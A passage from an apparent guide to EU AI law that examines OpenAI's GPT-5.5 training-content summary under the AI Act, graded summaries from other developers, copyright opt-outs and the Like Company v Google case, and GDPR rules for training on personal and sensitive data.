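The bands refer to the data left after filtering. A developer that collects 20 trillion tokens of text and keeps one trillion therefore ticks the middle band, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI ticks the highest band for all four kinds of data. Readers learn that GPT-5.5 used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but cannot tell whether it used 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

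Two further fields cover the latest date of collection and the languages in the data. OpenAI states that "some data" dates from no later than February 2026, which leaves open whether other data is newer. It reports strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, but gives no share for any of them.

### Datasets from other parties

Providers must name and link every large public dataset they used. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind, measured after filtering. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A free collection of two million books, at about 100,000 tokens each, would total 200 billion tokens, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it. Because the threshold is a percentage, a developer that gathers more public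 data can leave larger datasets unnamed.

OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It gives no link or dates and does not explain which parts it selected. The form requires a link and, where a provider used only part of a dataset, an explanation of how it chose that part. Common Crawl is published in dated snapshots, so website owners cannot check whether their pages were included without knowing which snapshot OpenAI used.

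OpenAI also reports using public image datasets but names none. Either its list is incomplete or no image dataset exceeded the 3 per cent threshold, in which case the company must have used at least 34, since 33 datasets of 3 per cent each make only 99 per cent.

For data licensed from rightsholders, providers state on the form only whether they have concluded such licences and for which kinds of data. The European Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the licences because they are parties to the contracts, but an author may not know about a contract that their publisher signed. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of ticking yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content, access to archives, or both.

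Developers must name private datasets from anyone else, such as a data broker, only if the datasets' use is already public knowledge. Otherwise, they can describe the content in general terms, including whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. OpenAI says that partners gave it access to data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

### Crawled websites and the top 10 per cent

A provider that collects web pages itself must name its crawlers and state their purpose, the period of collection and how they treat paywalls and robots.txt. OpenAI covers these points fairly fully. It designed its crawler, GPTBot, to follow robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls, and the pages date from about 2018 to December 2025. The crawler's name is probably the most useful entry in the document for website owners, who can use it to block future visits.

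In the next field, providers must list the top 10 per cent of all domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each, "in a representative manner across all modalities" (kinds of data, such as text or video). Small and medium-sized firms must list 5 per cent of the names or 1,000, whichever is lower, so the cap applies once they have crawled more than 20,000 domains. If each crawled 50 million domains, a small firm would list 1,000 and a large one five million. The form allows a downloadable file, and five million names would take up about 100 megabytes, assuming 20 bytes for each.

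The scope of the rule was disputed from the start, as MLex's headline *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* indicates. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), a commentary by Open Future, an advocacy group that had drafted its own template, points out that the wording leaves unclear whether a provider ranks all its data together or each modality separately, and that it sets no common measure for the size of a text and a film.

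A hypothetical crawl of 20 domains shows how much the results depend on interpretation. Sizes are in gigabytes after filtering. Token counts are based on assumed rates of 250 million tokens per gigabyte of text, 2.5 million per gigabyte of images and one million per gigabyte of video.

| Domain | Text | Images | Video | Total | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| news.example | 300 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 75.2 |
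| forum.example | 200 | 10 | 10 | 220 | 50.0 |
| photos.example | 4 | 900 | 6 | 910 | 3.3 |
| art.example | 4 | 500 | 6 | 510 | 2.3 |
| video.example | 4 | 6 | 6,000 | 6,010 | 7.0 |
| lectures.example | 8 | 12 | 2,000 | 2,020 | 4.0 |
| 14 smaller sites, each | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 |

Ten per cent of 20 domains is two, and 5 per cent is one.

| Reading of the rule | A large company lists | A small firm lists |
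|---|---|---|
| One ranking by file size | video, lectures | video |
| One ranking by tokens | news, forum | news |
| A separate ranking for each modality | news, forum, photos, art, video, lectures | news, photos, video |
| The largest sites that together hold 10 (or 5) per cent of the content | video by file size, or news by tokens | The same |
| A description of the kinds of site | No names | No names |

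With a single ranking, the developer can determine whether newspapers or video platforms appear by choosing the unit of measurement. The two image sites don't appear under either unit. Open Future had proposed a separate list for each modality for this reason.

Separate rankings also seem the best reading of the present text, since a list of only video sites does not represent all modalities. The share-of-content reading is weak because the rule refers to a percentage of domain names, and the alternative of 1,000 for small firms is also a number of names. The European Commission repeats in its published FAQ that it expects a list of the top 10 per cent of all domains scraped, but this does not settle the question of modalities or the unit.

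OpenAI took the last reading in the table. Its entry mentions academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals, but names none of them. The field, however, calls for a list. The European Commission's notice gives OpenAI's reading some support by twice describing the domain information as being in "summarised narrative form", but a footnote to that phrase states that the form requires a list of domain names and repeats the 10 per cent rule.

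The European Commission restated its view in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, a reply to the resolution that Parliament adopted on 10 March 2026. The Commission wrote that summaries should include all large public datasets, the names of crawlers, the period of collection, a comprehensive description of the content and a list of the top 10 per cent of domains. OpenAI supplied the crawler's name, the period and a description that was hardly comprehensive, but did not supply the list of domains.

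Even a perfect list of domains would have a large gap, because it covers only what the provider crawled itself or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web pages from there need not list any domains. Anyone who knows which snapshot the developer used can still look up the sites it contains. This is not possible for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI left out both the domain names and the snapshot.

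### User data, synthetic data and filtering

The form has two yes-or-no questions about user data. OpenAI answers no to whether it trained the model on users' interactions with "the AI model", and yes to whether it trained the model on users' interactions with its other services and products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The answers are consistent if "the AI model" means GPT-5.5 itself, which had no users before its release. Still, someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI trained the model on no user data. The form does not require providers to state how much user data they used or from which years, and it leaves out customers' data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

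For synthetic data, a provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated it and link to that model's summary, if there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide information that includes, where needed, a general description of their training data. Without this requirement, a developer could train an internal model on material it did not want to disclose, use that model to generate training data for its public model, and report only "synthetic data". OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as one of the models it used, but does not name the specialised internal and third-party models it also used or describe their training data. Its entry therefore does little to rule out such concealment. A separate field covers data that fits no other category, such as books a company scanned itself or examples written by people it hired. OpenAI reports that experienced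 professionals created examples of real office work.

In the last part of the form, on processing, providers describe how they respected rights reservations and what they did to keep out illegal content, in particular child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. For opt-outs, OpenAI again refers to robots.txt, and adds elsewhere that it applies the same signals to public web datasets where it has them. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, matching against known files and automatic classifiers, so readers cannot tell whether it used any particular one on this model.

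### Trade secrets and updates

The European Commission deliberately asked for more detail about public sources than about licensed and private ones. Providers do not have to disclose the exact mixture of their data. The form also expressly excludes how they select data to make a model more capable, which probably accounts for much of the commercial value.

The Commission already weighed trade secrets against outsiders' rights when it chose the fields, so a provider has little ground to leave a required field empty for secrecy. The notice lets providers omit some details that are impracticable to obtain, but it has no general exception for commercially sensitive ones.

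A provider that trains a released model further on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content. If OpenAI has kept training GPT-5.5 in this way, the next update to its summary is due by 29 January 2027. Several models may share one summary only if its content would be identical for each. A fine-tuned version can have a short summary that covers the added data and links to the original model's summary. The provider should publish the summary where it is easy to find on its website, and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model to the public.

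### Grades for the published summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these summaries. They broke the form into 242 checks, grouped under six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. Graders score each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weight the score by the check's importance, and leave out fields that do not apply to the model.

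By January 2026 they had found only five documents to grade:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The lowest-scoring document was one that Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary. It followed the form's general structure but lacked whole sections, and its answer to one question about public data was an assurance that Microsoft follows the law on personal information. The search found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

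Some of these companies had published a few sentences instead. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced OpenAI's statement on GPT-5, which listed public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and trainers. Google and Mistral had written similar short passages for their new models.

The Apertus summary is more complete. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the Swiss team filled in every field for its four models, noted which did not apply, and earned full marks for its public datasets. But it also had less to disclose than OpenAI. The score sheet has no usefulness result for private, crawled, user or synthetic data, apparently because the team had none to report. The summary is therefore a good example for the section on public datasets, but it doesn't show how to list domains from a large private crawl. Bria AI's high marks also call for caution, because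 the company trained only on licensed data, and the form requires almost no information about such data.

When enforcement began, the graders' research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted the summaries again. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, 38 of which the group had graded, and 20 models that the group thought should have a summary but did not. Most summaries received about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version they used, and Mistral had not identified its crawler, which website owners need to know to block it. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's appeared on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

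Many more summaries have appeared since. The tracker on AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that the group considers missing one. Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 have a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 have a D+ or lower for usefulness. GPT-5.5's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. No graded summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI has higher than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. In August the group had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but the tracker now includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent as well.

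These grades depend heavily on the graders' choices. The graders set the weights themselves and had not tested them with publishers, regulators or developers. To reward companies that go further than the law requires, they also counted the form's optional fields as if they were mandatory. A provider that does exactly what the law requires therefore loses marks, so a C does not prove a breach. The graders had no access to anyone's training data, so even an A+ shows only that a summary is well written and appears complete.

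The count of missing summaries also depends on a judgement about whether derived models need their own. AI Accountability Lab accepted that GPT-5.6 Sol might not need a separate summary if it derives from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one, but decided to count such models separately in future.

The missing domain lists don't depend on any weighting. The form requires them, and in August the group had found none.

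### Whether fuller summaries would protect anyone's rights

Blankvoort and colleagues recount that in January 2026 Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, asked why there were no summaries. Google and OpenAI replied that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. Their answer had some merit because the 10 per cent rule is so loosely worded, but it does not explain the missing link to Common Crawl.

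Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, counter that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too. This is convincing as an argument about cost, since a company that crawled millions of websites has already stored their names. But small open developers mostly use public data, and naming it reveals little they wanted to hide, whereas a company with a large private crawl may fear that each site it names will bring a lawsuit.

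*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers may rationally choose not to disclose under AB 2013, a similar Californian law, because full disclosure can expose them to copyright or privacy claims that cost far more than the penalty for silence. That penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, changes the calculation, provided the AI Office imposes such fines. According to AI Accountability Lab, the AI Office is already investigating compliance with the summary duty.

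Secrecy from competitors is a weaker reason to withhold the list. In a December 2025 commentary, Open Future argued that all the large developers train on much the same public web, so proper summaries would show nearly identical domain lists and reveal nothing of value. Nobody can test this claim until at least two of them publish such summaries. Even if they do start with much the same data, developers differ in what they filter out and how often they repeat the rest, and the form lets them keep those choices secret.

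Open Future's argument also suggests that if the lists all look alike, a rightsholder will learn little from them about any one company. The group accepts that individuals may not be able to learn from the summaries whether a developer used their data. It still considers the summaries useful in public debate, because proof that every large model draws on the same sources could shift attention from policing each act of collection to sharing the resulting income with those who maintain the public web.

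Shen and colleagues are more sceptical. They describe three fallacies in laws that treat data disclosure like the nutrition label on food. The one that bears most directly on the EU's template is a "specification gap" between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. They match each aim with the least information that would serve it:

| What someone wants to know | What they need at minimum |
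|---|---|
| Whether the data includes personal information at all | A description |
| Whether it includes their own name or work | A way to ask about a particular item and get a yes or no |
| Whether it represents the population fairly | A large random sample, or the full data |

A training-content summary belongs in the first row, but copyright holders, whom recital 107 explicitly mentions, need the second. Even a complete list of the top 10 per cent of domains would help only publishers with large websites, and they would learn that the developer used their site but not which articles it used. A novelist whose book circulates on other people's websites would learn nothing from the list.

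Their "enforcement gap" concerns whether anyone checks that disclosures are true. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet in the decade from 1998 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Inspectors can test food in a laboratory, but an outsider with access only to a model cannot work out what it was trained on, because a model may have learned from a text and never reproduce it. The AI Office, unlike outsiders, can demand documents, but the European Commission has said it will not check work by work whether the training data included particular content.

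The remaining fallacy is assuming that disclosure changes what companies do. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found most people neither understand nor use the information in mandatory disclosures. This criticism may apply less to the EU's summaries, because their likely readers are collecting societies, journalists and regulators with the time and expertise to study them. However, the GPT-5.5 summary contains few of the names and dates those readers need.

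Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) objects that such laws focus on the wrong information, because knowing what a dataset contains does not reveal the practices and reasons that shaped it. Orr sees little prospect of accountability while those stay hidden. For instance, the EU form has no required field for a quality filter like the Allen Institute's, which was trained partly on users' chatbot conversations. Open Future had asked for filtering and annotation methods to be disclosed in enough detail for an audit, and warned that the form's "general descriptions" would invite stock phrases.

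The summary still has uses despite these criticisms. Website owners can block a crawler once they know its name, researchers can examine a named dataset, and regulators can pursue a specific false statement in a public document. OpenAI could supply the domain names and the Common Crawl versions without a change in the law. Answering a novelist's question would require a different instrument, and the European Commission has outlined a modest one. It recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used content from a domain that is not on the published list. This arrangement is voluntary and covers domains rather than individual works, and OpenAI's summary does not mention it. In its reply to Parliament, the Commission promised to explore further ways for rightsholders to get the information they need, and to revise the template if experience shows a need for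 changes.

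## Checking copyright reservations and personal data

Before training on a text, a developer must establish that copyright law allows it to copy the text and that data protection law allows it to use any personal data the text contains. Passing one check doesn't satisfy the other. For example, a newspaper may let anyone mine its website, but its report of a trial can still contain personal data, such as details of a defendant's illness.

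### The exception for text and data mining

Copying a protected work normally requires permission, and a crawler copies every page it fetches. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for *text and data mining*, defined as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Commercial developers can use the exception if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved its use. For material on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of a proper reservation. Once a rightsholder has reserved the use of a work, the developer needs permission. Rightsholders cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

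Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act separately requires developers to have a copyright policy, which must include using state-of-the-art technologies to identify and respect reservations. The AI Office supervises the policy, while a publisher seeking damages for copying has to sue in a national court. A developer with a sound policy can still lose such a case if its crawler misreads one file. The AI Office can also act on a poor policy before any publisher has proved that the developer copied its articles.

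The Code of Practice's copyright chapter turns this duty into five measures. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the Code, lists the evidence a signatory would need to prove that it kept its commitments.

| Measure | What a signatory commits to | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Keep one up-to-date policy document and assign responsibility for it | Dated versions, names of those responsible |
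| Lawful crawling | Not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers; exclude sites that courts or authorities have found to infringe persistently on a commercial scale | Crawler settings, access status of each page, version of the exclusion list |
| Rights reservations | Follow robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable protocols | The signal as found, its date, the crawler's decision |
| Infringing outputs | Take proportionate technical measures against outputs that reproduce protected training content; prohibit infringing uses | Memorisation tests for each model version |
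| Complaints | Name a contact point and deal with substantiated complaints within a reasonable time | The complaint, the search the developer ran, the reply |

The crawling measures cover only what a signatory crawls itself or has others crawl for it. A developer that takes all its web pages from Common Crawl can comply with these measures without checking any robots.txt files, although copyright law and Article 53(1)(c) still apply to the copies it makes. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, welcomed the chapter's direction but noted remaining shortcomings. It urged signatories to adopt a public copyright policy and a complaint procedure with time limits.

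### What counts as a reservation

A robots.txt file consists of groups of rules, each addressed to a crawler by name, so a site owner who wants to refuse training but stay visible in search engines has to know the name of every training crawler. Some owners have instead reserved their rights in a sentence in their terms of use, and courts disagree on whether that is machine-readable. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts rulings from Hamburg and Amsterdam that differ on whether to treat a reservation as a declaration to people or an instruction to machines.

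Site owners may soon have a simpler way to state their preference on AI training. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would read it from one shared robots.txt group, `__usage_ai-training`. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee submitted the draft specification the same day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. None of the three companies was honouring the signal yet. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out that publishers would still depend on each company to keep its promise, on its own timetable.

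The signal may have more force in Europe than "voluntary" suggests. Signatories to the Code have committed to follow later versions of robots.txt once the IETF has shown that they are workable. A court may well treat a rightsholder's signal that crawlers can plainly read as a reservation under Article 4, even if a company has not promised to honour it.

Companies will also apply the signal differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will apply it to both training and *grounding*, in which its Gemini chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. A site that still relies on those tags will then lose its opt-out at Microsoft. Parliament had asked that no new mechanism invalidate earlier refusals.

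Because the rules are so unsettled, a developer should store the robots.txt file, the page's tags and the relevant terms of use as its crawler found them, with the date. If its log records only "permitted" and a court later decides that terms of use count as a valid reservation of rights, the developer can't tell which pages the ruling affects.

### Opt-outs that come after the crawl

Suppose a developer crawls a news site in March, when nothing on the site forbids it. The publisher adds a reservation in June, and training starts in July. The March copy was lawful, but it is less clear whether the developer may still train on it in July. Article 4(2) of the Copyright Directive supports the developer, because it allows copies to be kept for as long as text and data mining requires. The publisher can reply that training copies the text again, so the reservation in force in July should govern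 the July copies.

A cautious developer would recheck all reservations just before freezing the data for a training run, as the Swiss team behind Apertus does when it applies new opt-outs to old crawls. Removing data after that point takes far more work. If the publisher has 1,200 articles of about 1,000 tokens each, they account for 1.2 million tokens in a corpus of 20 trillion, or 0.000006 per cent. Removing them in June takes a search and a deletion. Removing their influence from a finished model with 100 billion parameters would mean repeating a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Researchers are working on *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model to remove the effect of particular data, but it is hard to prove that a model has lost a text rather than just stopped reproducing it.

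Even an early opt-out misses many copies of a work, because robots.txt applies to a website, not to the work itself. A publisher can't edit the robots.txt file of another site that reposted its article, and a photographer who sells through an agency can't edit the agency's.

### An agreed list and a registry

The European Commission is trying to settle which signals developers must obey. Its consultation closed on 23 January 2026, after an extension recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission then planned to hold workshops with rightsholders and developers, publish a list of generally agreed protocols, and review the list at least every two years.

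Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* mentions several candidate protocols. TDMRep and TDM·AI were designed for opt-outs under Article 4, while C2PA and IPTC PLUS are broader and have their own vocabularies. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a report from an association of picture agencies, says the aim is a list of technically feasible and broadly accepted protocols. Requiring broad acceptance gives developers some influence over the list, since a protocol they all ignore can hardly meet that criterion.

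The European Commission replied to Parliament that the talks were still under way, as was a feasibility study on a registry of reservations. The registry would use digital fingerprints computed from the content. In principle, a developer could then recognise a reserved photograph or article wherever its crawler found it, whereas robots.txt covers only the site that hosts it. But someone would have to check that the people who register works own them, and a fingerprint that tolerates small edits will sometimes match the wrong work.

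Parliament went further, proposing that the EU Intellectual Property Office manage the list of exclusions. It also called for a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a protected work if the developer had not been fully transparent about its sources. A developer without records for individual documents could hardly rebut such a presumption. The Commission's reply doesn't mention the presumption.

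### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs news portals, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's only example, which involves an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep that the article did not mention.

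The company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, not on copyright in the articles. That right covers online use of press publications. The Hungarian court asked whether training involves reproduction, whether Article 4 permits it, and whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce an article or make it available to the public.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November. He recommended that the judges leave the training questions unanswered. He argued that nothing showed Google had trained on these articles and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still gave his views on the questions, but warned that some were provisional. In his view, training involves copying protected works, but Article 4 generally permits it. He also found that this reading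 satisfies copyright law's *three-step test*, which limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the limits that Szpunar set. Developers may not draw on obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must respect opt-outs, including those made through robots.txt. A sentence in the terms of use may also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Szpunar suggested that rightsholders use the AI Act's training-content summary to check whether a developer honoured their opt-out. That is optimistic, because in August AI Accountability Lab found no summary that named the websites a provider had crawled.

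Szpunar would protect an article's wording and presentation from reuse in chatbot answers, but not its facts. A chatbot could infringe if it accessed the article unlawfully, such as by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reused the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original. The dolphin answer probably does not meet that test.

Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's assumptions about the market in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 premises about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found. This matters for the three-step test because an opt-out protects a publisher only if it can afford to use it. Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious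 because the facts of the case were so unclear.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not ruled. Its press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), says that the opinion doesn't bind the judges, who were only beginning to deliberate. If they leave the training questions open, those questions may soon come before the Court again. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright before the Court, C-806/26 and C-829/26.

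### What the judgment could change in the record

If the Court adopts Szpunar's view of training, a developer's defence will depend on lawful access and the absence of a reservation. Dated copies of robots.txt files and terms of use would become its main evidence, and old crawls without them would be harder to defend.

If the Court instead decides that Article 4 doesn't cover training, opt-out records will lose most of their value. A developer would need permission for each protected work, so it would have to know which works it holds, who owns them and what each licence allows. Records kept by domain wouldn't be enough, because a single news site can carry agency reports, photographs and guest columns with different owners.

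Where a model is trained could matter too. Szpunar also examined whether EU copyright law can protect against training outside the Union. Parliament wants EU law to apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained. Until the Court settles this, a developer should record the country where its servers copied the data.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, that the memorised lyrics were copies, and that the mining exception did not cover them. On that reasoning, a developer could satisfy both conditions of Article 4 and still infringe, so it needs memorisation tests as well as crawl logs.

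### A lawful basis for training on personal data

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A developer can't ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so it usually relies on *legitimate interests* under Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that serves a legitimate purpose unless the affected people's interests outweigh it.

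In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted that this basis can work for training. The developer must pass a three-part test:

- It names an interest that is lawful, specific and real, such as building an assistant that answers users' questions.
- It shows that it needs the personal data for that purpose and that no less intrusive method would do.
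- It weighs its interest against the rights of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect.

Someone who posts on a public forum under their own name may expect search engines to find the post, but probably does not expect a company to train on it ten years later. The EDPB therefore gave weight to measures that reduce the intrusion, such as leaving out sensitive sources, respecting robots.txt, waiting between collection and training so that people can object, and letting them object without giving a reason. The robots.txt file saved for the copyright check also serves as evidence for the personal data check.

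The test can favour a developer. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced its plan and let users object. The ruling is of limited help to a company that scrapes strangers' websites, because that company has no such relationship with the people in its data.

Using sensitive data is harder to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of information on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but an EDPB task force on ChatGPT warned in 2024 that data being accessible online is not enough to meet this condition. Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse Article 9. Any large web crawl contains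 sensitive data, so a developer should at least record which filters it used to exclude this data and how much they missed in a sample.

### When the model itself is personal data

Under Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through ordinary queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that repeats a private person's telephone number from its training data would fail this test.

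Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because their parameters hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. This describes the parameters correctly, but the right prompt may still recover a text from them. The EDPB's case-by-case test therefore seems better, though it leaves developers with the difficult task of proving that a model holds no personal data. To do so, they need results from extraction attacks on each model version. A developer that can't document its measures may be in breach of its duty of accountability even if nobody has extracted anything.

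If a developer trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation. If the model does contain personal data, the original breach may affect its later use, and a company that deploys it should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. Authorities can order a developer to delete part of a dataset, the whole dataset or, in a serious case, the model.

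### Access and erasure after training

A person can ask what data a company holds on them, object to its use and demand its erasure. The company normally has one month to respond. A developer can handle much of this for its training corpus if it has an index. But a search for a common name will return thousands of documents about other people, and handing them over would disclose those people's data. The person will have to supply more details, such as a web address or an employer.

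Article 11 of the GDPR eases the conflict between deleting the key that links conversations to a user and being able to act on that user's objection. A developer need not keep identifying information solely to comply with the GDPR, and if it can show that it can't identify someone, most of that person's rights don't apply unless they provide the missing information. Relying on this is reasonable for old data that the developer has no other reason to link to anyone, but it would be a poor excuse if the developer destroyed the key just before training. It is better to store the key separately and delete it only after users have had time to object.

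After an erasure request, the developer can delete the documents, block them from future crawls and leave them out of the next model, but these steps do not change the existing model. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advised in 2025 that a developer may filter outputs where retraining would be disproportionate. It preferred filters based on general rules against disclosing personal data over filters based on a blacklist of names. A filter stops the developer's own chatbot from repeating the data, but not copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

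The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They would expressly state that developers can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI development, allow leftover sensitive data to remain in training sets under safeguards, and narrow the definition of personal data. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the narrower definition. The AI Omnibus, a separate proposal the Commission made at the same time, became law in July without changing the GDPR. Developers can't rely on the GDPR amendments unless Parliament and the Council adopt them.

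### Sensitive data to find and correct bias

One new permission for sensitive data is already law. Before July 2026, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text published by the Official Journal of the European Union sets six conditions:

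- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
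- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have sufficed.

The GDPR's other requirements still apply, and the permission doesn't extend to general training.

A recital to the Omnibus gives tools that score applications for public permits as an example of where bias can do harm. Suppose a city uses such a tool, built on a general-purpose model, for street-trading permits. The city tests it on 1,000 past applicants whom its officers judged eligible, and the tool approves 870 of them, or 87 per cent. This rate doesn't show whether the tool is biased.

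The city begins with synthetic data, changing the names on identical applications, and finds no difference in the scores. It then compares two districts, one with a larger share of residents from an ethnic minority. It asks the applicants for their ethnic origin only after these two tests. For simplicity, the example assumes that they all answer, although Article 4a doesn't oblige them to.

| Eligible applicants | Number | Approved | Rate |
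|---|---|---|---|
| North district (100 minority, 200 majority) | 300 | 255 | 85.0% |
| South district (100 minority, 600 majority) | 700 | 615 | 87.9% |
| Ethnic minority | 200 | 150 | 75.0% |
| Ethnic majority | 800 | 720 | 90.0% |

The districts differ by 2.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.7, so the city could easily have attributed the difference to chance. The ethnic groups differ by 15 points, with a margin of about 6.4. The district comparison hid most of this gap because both districts are ethnically mixed. The city can use these results as its written justification for using sensitive data, since neither of the two alternatives it tried revealed the problem.

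The city discovers that the tool marks down foreign trade certificates, which the name test could not have detected. The city is not allowed to send the applicants' ethnic data to the tool's provider or the model's developer, but it can share the totals and the suspected cause. After a correction, the tool approves 174 of the 200 minority applicants and 712 of the 800 others. The gap is now 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the real gap could be as large as 7 points. Article 4a doesn't define how small a gap must be before the bias counts as corrected. Once the city decides the bias is corrected, it must delete the ethnic data, so it will have to collect the data again to repeat the test when the developer releases a new version of the model.

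## Documenting the model and meeting the rules for high-risk systems

The developer of a general-purpose model must document it so that authorities can check it and other companies can build on it. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents of the technical file for authorities, and Annex XII lists a shorter set of facts for downstream providers. A downstream provider that makes a high-risk system then writes its own technical file and instructions for its customers, relying partly on the model developer's documentation.

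### Who sees what

Besides the details of training data, the annexes in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act require the following:

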